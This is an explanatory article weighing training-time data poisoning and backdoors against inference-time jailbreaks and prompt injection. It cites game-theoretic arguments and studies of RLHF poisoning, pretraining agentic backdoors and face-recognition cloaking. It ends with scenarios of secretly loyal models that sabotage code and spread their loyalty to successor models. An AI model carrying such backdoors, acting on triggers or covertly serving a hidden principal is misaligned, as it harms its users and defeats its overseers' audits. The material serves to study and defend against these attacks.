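# Training-time and inference-time attacks on AI models: cost, stealth and payoff

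## Two kinds of attack and who moves first

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools, learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An attacker can try to make a model misbehave in two ways. A training-time attack changes the model's training data, training process or weights before the developer deploys it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain everything the model has learned. An inference-time attack uses the inputs the finished model receives and doesn't change the model itself. "Inference" means running a model after training.

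*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's attack taxonomy, treats training versus deployment as a major division among attacks on generative systems. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same division but adds a separate heading for abuse of systems already in use.

Neither kind of attack is clearly better for the attacker. Someone who tampers with training has to commit to an attack long before the model exists, usually without seeing the result, but may gain some control over a product that many people use. Attacking the finished model allows repeated attempts, each informed by the last response, but a success often produces only one bad conversation. Much of the comparison depends on timing, so it helps to know how a model is made.

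### The life of a model, and where attacks get in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, splits AI development into six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages.

Developers gather training examples from across the internet, then filter them and remove duplicates. Attackers can exploit this process through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This need not involve breaking into anything. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes active poisoners, who send corrupted samples directly to whoever is assembling a dataset, from passive ones, who leave them on the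 web to be collected. The scale of training data helps poisoners because no team of people reads all of it before training. One estimate cited by Vassilev and colleagues puts the right amount of training text for a model with 520 billion weights at 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Poison collected with the rest of the data takes effect then. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer who finds poison afterwards has a strong reason to look for a remedy other than starting again.

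Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably help people or refuse requests. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as sample answers and human ratings, to make it helpful and to teach it to refuse certain requests. Because some developers collect this data from large numbers of people, Vassilev and colleagues count post-training as a second opening for poisoners. Poison added during pretraining must also survive post-training to affect the finished model. An attack's persistence is how long it keeps working through further training, patches and new model versions.

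Many companies build on models that someone else trained, so an attacker can also skip the data and offer them a bad model. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" only for cases where the victim trains on tainted data, and "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. A model poisoner can test the model before releasing it, which a data poisoner generally can't do.

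Next the developer turns the model into a product, adding a chat window, web access and perhaps filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and opens it to users. Inference-time attacks start at this point. They can come through what the user types or through the web pages, emails and documents the model reads while working for the user. Agents, which are models given tools and left to work through a task, read a lot of this material and can act on it.

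The underlying weakness is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, and nothing in the format marks which parts it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

The last stage leads back to the earlier ones. Developers collect feedback, fix problems, train the model a little more and connect it to new sources of facts. An update may fix the weakness that an inference-time attack relied on, but it also brings in new training data, which gives a poisoner another chance to attack while the model is in use. A few attacks, such as retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing, don't fit clearly into either kind.

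### Whose model is it to attack?

An attack at either stage can come from the person using the model or from somebody else, and this difference matters as much to the payoff as the stage does.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who wants the model to perform a forbidden task well. The victims are the developer and anyone the user goes on to harm. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a forbidden area, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

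In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a line planted on a web page might lead an assistant to pass on its user's private files. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because their broader term also covers users who type overriding instructions themselves.) The attacker needs control over some document the model will read, but doesn't need an account with the service.

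Backdoors also usually harm people other than the attacker, but they originate in training. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or situation. The rest of the time, the model should perform like a clean one, since a visible drop in quality would reveal the backdoor. Early triggers for language models were short strings of characters that rarely appear in normal writing. The survey by Fendley and colleagues includes later triggers that change sentence structure instead.

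Lu and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to an input, to insert the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe a way to harm strangers without the second kind of access. The attacker can tie the planted behavior to a subject, such as political issues, so that ordinary users trigger it when they ask about that subject.

A backdoor can also serve an attacker who later uses the model. Vassilev and colleagues mention triggers that act as a universal jailbreak, in effect a password for the attacker. So neither distinction determines the other, and we can't tell who gets hurt just from knowing that an attack happens at training time.

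Whether an attack happens in training or at inference affects its reach, the number of people or uses of a model it can affect. A jailbreak reaches one user's session unless its finder shares it, and a prompt injection on a web page reaches anyone whose assistant opens that page. A backdoor in a widely used model could in principle reach every user who meets the trigger. But the reach of inference-time attacks has probably been growing. Zhang and colleagues arrange attacks on deployed systems by the attacker's access, the system's power to act and the scope of the damage. Their sequence runs from simple overriding prompts in 2022 to attacks that involve several agents from 2025 on.

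The effectiveness of these attacks is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Comparing rates across the two kinds takes care because researchers normally measure a backdoor's rate with the poison already in the model and the trigger present. A rate near 100% therefore doesn't show whether anyone could have got the poison in. Papers also define other terms differently. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers used "stealthiness" to mean being hard to detect, while others used it to mean poisoning only a small fraction of the data.

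### The order of play

Suppose an attacker picks an attack *a* from some list, a defender picks a defense *d*, and s(a, d) is the chance that *a* succeeds against *d*. The attacker wants only to raise this chance and the defender wants only to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. If one side moves first and the other replies, it is a Stackelberg game.

Take a poisoner who commits first and whose move the defender can see. Whatever attack the poisoner picks, the defender will reply with the defense that hurts it most, so the sensible choice is the attack whose worst case is least bad. The poisoner gets

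max over a of min over d of s(a, d).

When someone attacks a finished model, the developer has already committed. An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to fit it, will find the best reply to whatever is in place. The developer can only choose the defense whose worst case is mildest, and the attacker gets

min over d of max over a of s(a, d).

Both formulas resemble others in the literature. Lu and colleagues write poisoning in the max-min form for the simplified case where attacker and trainer compete over a single quantity. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) describes data poisoning as a game in which the learner follows. Its example of a game in which the learner leads is strategic classification, where people adjust to a decision rule already in force. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues observe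 in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that attacks on a finished model favor the attacker because the defender has to commit first.

The second of these quantities is never smaller than the first:

max over a of min over d of s(a, d) ≤ min over d of max over a of s(a, d).

To prove this, take any attack a′ and any defense d′. A defender replying to a′ can hold the attack's success to s(a′, d′) or lower, because d′ is an available reply. An attacker replying to d′ can achieve s(a′, d′) or higher, because a′ is an available reply. So the success of a′ against the best defense to it is at most the success of the best attack against d′. This holds for every pair, including the attack with the best worst case and the defense that limits the attacker's success the most.

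Whoever moves first has to prepare for every possible response, because the other player can see that move before choosing. The two sides of the inequality are equal, and the order of play makes no difference, only when some attack and some defense are each the best response to the other.

### A toy game

The size of the gap depends on the game. The invented game below has three attacks and three defenses. Each defense stops one attack well but does little against the others. The entries are the attacker's chances of success.

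| | Defense 1 | Defense 2 | Defense 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Attack 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the attacker moves second, the defender's choice of defense hardly matters. The attacker can pick an attack that the defense doesn't match, such as Attack 2 or 3 against Defense 1, and succeed with probability 0.9. If the attacker moves first and the defender sees the move, the defender picks the matching defense and the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.1.

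In the third case, the attacker moves first but the defender doesn't see the move. Moving first then makes no strategic difference, because each side must choose without knowing the other's choice, as if they moved at the same time. Both have to randomize, because any predictable choice loses. A poisoner who always used Attack 1, for example, would always meet Defense 1. Let p be the probability of the attacker's most likely attack. The defender's best reply is to guard against that attack, which leaves the attacker with 0.9 − 0.8p. The attacker therefore wants p as small as possible. With three attacks, the smallest it can be is one third, which gives 0.9 − 0.8/3, or about 0.63. The same reasoning from the defender's side gives a probability of one third for each defense and the same 0.63.

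So moving first hurts the poisoner much more when the defender can see the poison. It lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 if the poison is visible, but only to 0.63 if it isn't. If the defender spots the poison half the time and guesses otherwise, the chance is about 0.37. Detection matters even more when there are more possible attacks and defenses. With ten attacks and ten matching defenses instead of three of each, an unseen poisoner's chance rises to 0.82, while a visible one's stays at 0.1.

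The figure of 0.9 for the attacker who moves second assumes that this attacker knows which defense is in place, and real developers don't always publish that. But an attacker can learn about a fixed defense by trying attacks against it. One who starts with a random attack, and switches to a different one if it fails, succeeds within two tries about 94% of the time (treating the tries as otherwise independent). Feedback can therefore replace nearly all of the benefit of advance knowledge. A data poisoner normally gets no second try on the same model. The nearest substitute is to rehearse on a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, and hope that the result carries over to the target they can't test.

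### What the defender knows

Which version of the game do real poisoners play? Researchers have made different assumptions here, and each seems reasonable for some situation.

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, model the attacker and defender as choosing simultaneously. The defender filters training data by discarding points too far from the center, and the attacker decides how far out to put the poison. They argue that in practice the attacker won't know the filter's strength and the defender won't know of the attack. Poison does more damage the farther out it is, but a tighter filter discards more genuine data. Except in a rare coincidence, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The attacker puts poison just inside the filter, the defender tightens the filter slightly, and the attacker moves the poison closer to the center. Eventually the poison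 does so little harm that the defender would do better to loosen the filter again.

The defender's remedy is to randomize, as in the toy game. Ou and Samavi tested this on a spam classifier, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. A defender who switched at random between two filter strengths kept 85.6% accuracy under the best attack, and one who switched among three kept 86.1%. The experiment was preliminary and used a simple classifier and 4,601 examples. A stranger could also control far less than 20% of a large language model's training text, so the argument probably carries over to such models better than the numbers do.

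Lu and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, consider either order of play realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning, and the order significantly affected their experimental results. Their main formulation also shows a problem with the max-min formula. In their formulation, the trainer moves second but trains as usual, choosing weights that fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data as closely as possible, while the attacker wants to cause errors on separate test data. Because the two sides have different objectives, the game isn't zero-sum. The poisoner can predict how an unsuspecting trainer will respond and plan around it, so moving first may not be a handicap.

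A poisoner whose method is public is at the other extreme. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues study people who alter their own photographs to confuse face recognition, using tools that a trainer can also download and train against. These people can't revise a picture once somebody has collected it, and they can't learn whether it worked. Their situation is close to the 0.1 case. Secretly poisoning a language model looks more like the 0.63 case, or like Lu and colleagues' case of an unsuspecting trainer, at least until somebody finds the poison.

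The inequality compares two orders of play over the same set of attacks, with the same payoff for success. But poisons and prompts are different attacks, and a planted document can do things that no typed request can, and vice versa. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that the best prompt succeeds more often than the best poison. The formulas also describe a single round, whereas developers patch deployed models and attackers try again.

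The payoffs also differ, possibly by a lot. In the toy game, a visible poisoner has a 0.1 chance of success and a jailbreaker has a 0.9 chance, so a successful poisoning must be worth nine times as much as a successful jailbreak for the two to do equally well on average. If the poisoner is unseen, it needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much. A backdoor in a model with millions of users could easily be worth more than nine times as much as a jailbreak, if the attacker can insert it and it survives the rest of training.

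## The case that attacking a finished model is the better bet

The case for attacking a finished model rests on the attacker's ability to change plans at inference time, which a poisoner loses once the developer has collected the data. People who hold this view mostly argue it by showing how badly committing early can turn out for the poisoner. Their most detailed evidence comes from face recognition, where the poisoners are ordinary people protecting their privacy and the "defender" is a company that wants to identify them.

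### Poisoned photographs

Some companies collect photographs from the web to build systems that identify people by their faces. Fawkes, a free program the University of Chicago released in July 2020, slightly alters people's pictures before they post them. LowKey, which followed in January 2021, does much the same through a website. Other people should hardly notice the changes. If the alterations work, a system trained on the altered pictures learns misleading features for that person and then fails to recognize them in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera.

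These systems depend on a feature extractor, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. To identify a new face, the system computes its list and returns the name attached to the nearest list in its records. Fawkes and LowKey alter a picture so that its list is far from the person's usual ones. Users have no access to the company's extractor, so both tools compute the alterations using surrogate models and rely on them having the same effect on the company's extractor.

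*Fawkes* (2020), the paper behind the first tool, claimed at least 95% protection however the company trained its models, and at least 80% even if some unaltered pictures leaked. People had downloaded the tool 500,000 times by April 2021.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that such promises came from studying the wrong game. In the usual static game, a person starts with labeled pictures (X, Y), alters them to get X′, and gives (X′, Y) to the trainer, who trains a model f. The person wins if f misidentifies a new, unaltered picture and X′ still looks similar to X. The game ends there, so the trainer cannot react.

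Their dynamic game has many rounds. In each round the trainer collects newly altered pictures and keeps all the old ones, and both sides can change their methods. Suppose that in round 10 the trainer discovers a training method that resists the poison people used up to round 6. The trainer can then use only the pictures from the first six rounds. This works because faces change slowly, so a system that has learned someone's face at 20 can still recognize it reliably at 30. Better poison in round 11 doesn't help, since the trainer doesn't need any pictures from that round.

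One of the study's authors, Carlini (2022), in *A collection of things you can (and can not do)*, reduced the problem to the order of two logical symbols. Someone attacking finished models needs only

∀ model ∃ alteration,

meaning that for every model there is some alteration that fools it. The poisoner needs

∃ alteration ∀ model,

a single alteration that fools every model. This is much harder, for the same reason that the max-min in the earlier inequality can't exceed the min-max.

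### The trainer who adapts and the trainer who waits

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two kinds of reply on FaceScrub, which contains more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity was the poisoner. The researchers used a tool's strongest setting to alter the 70% of that person's pictures used for training, left everyone else's pictures alone, and tested the system on the poisoner's remaining, unaltered pictures. They repeated each experiment with 20 different celebrities and averaged the error rates. With a standard extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified people who had poisoned their pictures 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

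The first trainer adapts to the tools. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on other people's photographs and see what they do. The researchers made altered copies of the pictures of 265 of the celebrities, then trained the extractor further until it gave the same name to the altered and unaltered versions. They didn't need to know how the tools worked internally. The poisoner was never one of the 265, yet the error rate for poisoners fell to that of the average user. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a later commentary on the study, reports an error rate of 5–8% for all users after this training.

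The other trainer waits for a better extractor and applies it to the old pictures, without knowing that anyone has poisoned them. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the extractor used to create its poisoned pictures. An updated version from April 2021 caused 100% errors on its own surrogate extractor and also worked against several older extractors. But it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before the update.

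LowKey did better than Fawkes. In a worked example on one celebrity in *FaceCure*, the code that Florian Tramèr published with the study, MagFace identified every test picture altered with Fawkes and none altered with LowKey. To beat LowKey, the researchers had to build their own extractor from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. With that extractor, the average error rate under LowKey was 16%, about twice the rate for unaltered pictures. LowKey therefore still had some effect, but being recognized 84% of the time leaves a person little privacy. The researchers knew of no face recognition system that used CLIP, so Fawkes's failure against MagFace is better evidence that waiting works in practice.

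Updating Fawkes didn't protect earlier users either, because their old pictures could still be used to identify them. When half of a person's pictures carried the original Fawkes alterations and half carried the new ones, the error rate was only 6%, even on the extractor that the new version had completely defeated.

The team used ordinary image classification to test whether poison generally weakens over time. They altered images to fool four classifiers from 2015, which cut the share of images with the right label among the classifiers' top five guesses from 93% to zero. The altered images were generally less effective against newer classifiers, though the trend wasn't smooth. The share was 36% on a classifier from December 2015 and 86% on one from October 2020, compared with 97% for the 2020 classifier on unaltered images. When only the top guess counted, the alterations cut the 2020 classifier's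 accuracy from 83% to 57%.

A company might still hesitate to use a more robust extractor if it were less accurate for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided that loss of accuracy by running the most accurate extractor first and using the robust one only when the match looked weak. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

The experiments favored the trainer by using pictures from tidy collections and having only one person poison at a time. But they also favored the poisoner by requiring the system to get the name right on its first guess, when police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. A second set of tests, on more than 11,000 pictures of 150 celebrities, gave similar results.

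The paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion, according to ICLR Blogposts. Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that he expected countermeasures in the short term but a significant role for such tools in the long run. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, by contrast, think the tools fail in the long run. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, found none that gave lasting protection and noted recent work suggesting that a company that keeps adapting may always win in the end, at least against tools of this type.

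Newer research supports the view that particular poisons become less effective over time, but it also shows that people are still finding new ones. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes Fawkes as having limited robustness to common image transformations. *AuraMask* (2026) tested a new set of photo filters, the best of which cut recognition accuracy by an average of 93.9% across several models, including one that the designers hadn't used in building it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had expected this, saying that someone could design a poison that defeats CLIP but that it would fail against later models.

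Their remark that attacks on a finished model favor the attacker is about cases their games don't cover, such as people changing their appearance, for instance with makeup, at the moment a camera sees them. The attacker also keeps past successes, because no later patch can take back an answer that a chatbot has already given to a jailbreaker. By contrast, a photograph that protected someone in 2021 can identify them in 2022 if face recognition improves.

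### "Somewhat defense-favored"

Researchers have made a similar argument about language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The finding could have encouraged poisoners, so the team had to explain why they were publishing it. In its announcement, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" and gave several reasons.

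The main disadvantage of poisoning is that the attacker has to choose the poison first. Developers can then inspect both the training data and the trained model, and adapt their search to what they find. A warning that poisoning is practical therefore gives developers a reason to look, but the attacker can't change the poison already in their data.

Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting material they control into a particular developer's training data, not the number of documents they need. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned web page could simply make that page longer. This is consistent with the warning at the start of the same announcement that anyone can publish text that might end up in a model's training data, because a page that might be included is much less useful to an attacker than one that certainly will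 be, particularly if the attacker can't check.

Finally, the poison has to survive post-training and any defenses aimed at it. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, because they didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would last through realistic post-training.

This is a modest claim about whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers, and it doesn't compare poisoning with jailbreaks or prompt injection. It is also qualified by the word "somewhat," which The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* left out when it reported that defenders "have the upper hand." The argument holds only if the developer's inspection can find something, and Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor.

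### Attackers who can see the defense

The best evidence on attacks against finished models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It found that attackers who adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

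This is strong evidence that a fixed defense is likely to fail once an attacker can study it, but weaker evidence that an attacker should prefer this route. The researchers assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and they say they weren't trying to measure how hard any particular defense is to break. The study shows that these defenses fail, but not that an attacker could break them with little computing power. The researchers also tested the defenses one at a time, and a company can use several together.

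On computing power, Nasr and colleagues answer that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's limitations. A defense may legitimately rely on an attack needing more computation than anyone can perform, as much of cryptography does. But they argue that nobody should call a defense secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in 24 hours. They leave more efficient attacks to future work.

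That seems right as a standard for judging defenses. But an attacker choosing between jailbreaking and poisoning a model needs to know what the attack would cost. A government could easily pay for a day on a cluster, but the expense might rule out the attack for a teenager at home.

### Do faces tell us about language models?

The face recognition study is the most complete demonstration that committing first can ruin an attack, but it may not apply as well to someone planting a backdoor in a language model. In his talk, Carlini lists protecting people from face recognition among the things poisoning can't do, but backdooring a model among the things it can do.

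Poisoning attacks differ in how often they have to work. A person hiding from face recognition fails as soon as one good system recognizes them, so their poison has to defeat every future model, while a backdoor attacker may need to compromise only one release. Suppose, for illustration, that a poison has a 10% chance of working on each of five successive models, and that the results are independent. The chance that it works on all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance that it works on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real results wouldn't be independent, because a developer who finds a good filter will probably keep using it. That would lower the 41%, but the gap between the two probabilities would remain very large.

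Defenders of the view can reply, following Anthropic, that the developer can examine the data and the model before every release, so even one success may be hard to get. They can add that the attacker loses any hold on a release when the developer withdraws it. Still, a backdoor that works for a few months can do damage that no later model will undo. The jailbreaker had an advantage over the person with altered photographs because the jailbreaker keeps past successes, and the backdoor attacker has the same advantage once somebody has used the backdoor.

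Waiting also affects language models differently. A face recognition company loses little by waiting, since it can run its old pictures through a new extractor when one appears. *SoK* classes Fawkes and LowKey as attacks on a system's store of labeled faces, separate from attacks on the extractor's training. A poisoned language model has no such store to reprocess. The backdoor is in its weights, and removing it may require expensive retraining.

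Radiya-Dixit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They also tested systems that trained the whole model on the poisoned pictures instead of looking up the nearest stored face. Without a defense, the error rate for poisoners was about as high as with the lookup method. When the trainer added altered pictures of other people to the training set, the error rate fell to roughly that of unprotected users. Adapting can therefore work even when the poison affects the model's weights, but the trainer still needs the poisoning tool.

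Better models may not help language model developers the way they helped face recognition companies. The alterations in Fawkes exploited weaknesses of particular extractors, and newer extractors presumably had different ones. A language model learns a backdoor from examples, much as it learns everything else, so a model that learns better might pick up the backdoor more easily. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents while the amount of training data open to tampering increases. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. If it does, waiting for the next model could make the developer's problem worse.

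Secrecy also makes it harder for a trainer to adapt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' adaptive defense worked because anyone could use Fawkes and LowKey to produce matching pairs of clean and altered pictures. A developer facing a secret poison has no tool for making such pairs. The researchers also trained a program to detect altered pictures, and it caught 99.8% of those from a tool it had trained on. A version trained only on Fawkes did just as well on LowKey pictures, but one trained only on LowKey caught just 43.9% of Fawkes pictures, even though the two tools work on the same principle. This suggests that a developer can't count on experience with known poisons to reveal an unknown one.

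The researchers accept part of this. They note that adding secret randomness for each user might stop a trainer from learning to resist everyone's alterations by studying a few, although nobody yet knows how to build a tool that does this. They reply that such a tool would still fail against the trainer who waits, because that trainer doesn't need to know anything about the poison. This is a good answer for photographs, but for language models it depends on the assumption that newer models are unaffected by old poison, which Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt.

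The poisoner may not always move first. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) studies an attacker who knows the defender's training procedure and can see both the clean training data and the test data. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might know less, but assumes this much knowledge because a good defense should withstand even a well-informed attacker. Nasr and colleagues also mention several published defenses against poisoning and backdoors that later researchers broke. If a developer publicly describes its filters and training methods and reuses them from model to model, a poisoner can plan around them. In the toy game's terms, the developer has then moved first, even though the poison comes before the model.

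Those who favor attacking a finished model still have a strong argument, because a poisoner can't plan around filters that the developer adopts after collecting the data, only around those already in use.

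## The case that planting behavior before training is worth more

A poisoner might accept these handicaps because a success is worth much more. A developer runs copies of the same weights for all of a model's users, so behavior planted in the weights is in every copy. OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If planted behavior affected only one in a million of them, it would affect 1,200 people a week, and the attacker would have done the work once. A jailbreak can't easily match this because it works only for people who choose to type it.

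The trigger adds to the payoff, because the developer can test the model and release it without noticing anything. After that the attacker needs only the trigger, and the people harmed don't have to cooperate or even know that the attacker exists. (Prompt injection can harm such people too, which makes it the main rival for this purpose.)

Researchers have demonstrated much of this on small models. The largest claimed payoffs, though, depend on what people will trust future models to do.

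### One secret word

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who helps rate a model's answers during post-training and wants to plant a password that switches off its refusals.

The attack targeted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make models helpful and harmless. In RLHF, a rater writes a prompt, sees two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The main model then answers prompts, and training adjusts its weights so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

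Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the rated pairs:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(r(p, rejected) − r(p, chosen))) ].

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, whatever the rater's reasons for choosing it. A malicious rater can therefore write harmful requests, add a secret word to each, and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. Honest raters do the opposite on prompts without the word. A reward model that fits both sets of labels will have

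r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful), but r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, safe).

In the last stage, the main model trains on the same prompts, including the attacker's. The reward model now scores harmful answers higher whenever the secret word is present, so training makes those answers more likely. The attacker can't influence this stage directly, because the reward model has replaced the human raters.

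Corrupting the reward model took very few labels. Rando and Tramèr used a public collection of about 42,500 rated conversations and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations (212 of them) reduced this to 43% when the trigger was present, so the harmful answer scored higher in most pairs. Without the trigger, the figure was still about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

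The finished chat model was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the attacker generally had to poison about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for the backdoor to appear. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer ran the last stage twice, though the backdoor was then weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor hardly spread to other topics. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because honest raters often disagree, so the method already has to handle contradictory labels. They call the necessary share "likely impractical." If 100 raters did equal work, five of them would have to collude.

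An attacker who succeeded would have a single-word universal jailbreak that worked even on subjects absent from the poisoned data. This generality came from the reinforcement learning stage, which also made the attack difficult. Models trained on the same poisoned data only to imitate the preferred answers didn't carry the backdoor over to new prompts and topics.

The experiment assumed that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages and doesn't check for malicious labels. Checking is hard because this kind of data is supposed to contain harmful requests.

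### Fewer labels and wider access

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) later attacked direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains the main model on the rated pairs without a separate reward model. They needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for the kind of reinforcement learning that Rando and Tramèr studied. That makes sense if the reward model stage had protected the finished model.

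But a model can learn the attacker's preference without acting on it reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training two models with DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make the models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The share of pairs on which the models showed the planted preference rose from below 7% to above 98%. The attack worked much less consistently when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts.

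The attacker may not need a job as a rater either. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who sends prompts and rates the answers, as many chatbots invite users to do. A few hundred examples measurably changed the model's behavior, even when the researchers diluted them with honest feedback, and the change also appeared in normal conversations. The attack works only if the developer trains on user feedback, but Rando and Tramèr had already identified that practice as a likely weak point.

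In the fullest demonstration so far, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted the behavior during pretraining. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

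This design reduces the disadvantage of committing early. The attacker must choose a trigger and an address before training, but can replace the program at that address at any time, so the harm can be something the attacker hadn't thought of when planting the poison.

The backdoor survived the clean post-training, a test Souly and colleagues hadn't run on theirs. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. The attack worked better on larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, it succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest.

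Those rates count a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% on that measure is possible even if a single attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. The researchers use this measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attacker who wants to break into an organization, but not for one who needs a particular agent to act at a particular moment.

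The study also assumes that the poison gets into the training data, and 0.1% of that data is 100 million tokens. The largest model still showed some effect at one two-hundredth of that amount.

### Secret loyalties

The largest claimed payoff from tampering with training is a model that secretly works for somebody. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help those leaders carry out a coup. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 follow-up, says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use it. This actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. "Loyalty" here refers to the model's behavior, not to feelings.

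The agenda explains the motive for an attack mostly by listing what people already use models for. Millions of military personnel use them on classified networks. Models support military targeting, write and review a large amount of software, and do more and more of the work of building their successors. A state that controlled such a model could, for example, have it put weaknesses into other people's code without breaking into each organization separately. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that a state might also want to steal intellectual property, gain an advantage on the battlefield or sabotage infrastructure.

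Insiders have different motives and better access. *AI Integrity* mentions employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service, employees with strong ideological views or a grudge, and company executives, who might face unusual temptation if their AI suddenly became far more capable than everyone else's. A company could openly tell its model to favor the company, but keeping the loyalty secret avoids regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the same research effort, notes that these might deal with an open loyalty.

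Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how one successful attack could spread. In one scenario, a company hands nearly all of its AI research to a secretly loyal model. That model tampers with the next model's training to give it the same loyalty, and so on until every system the company makes serves the same principal. In another, an insider inserts a password into a running system's instructions or code, and copies of the model that have seen the password pass it on to other copies. Jailbreaking a single conversation gives an attacker nothing comparable. But Forethought calls the piece a rough note, and thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research.

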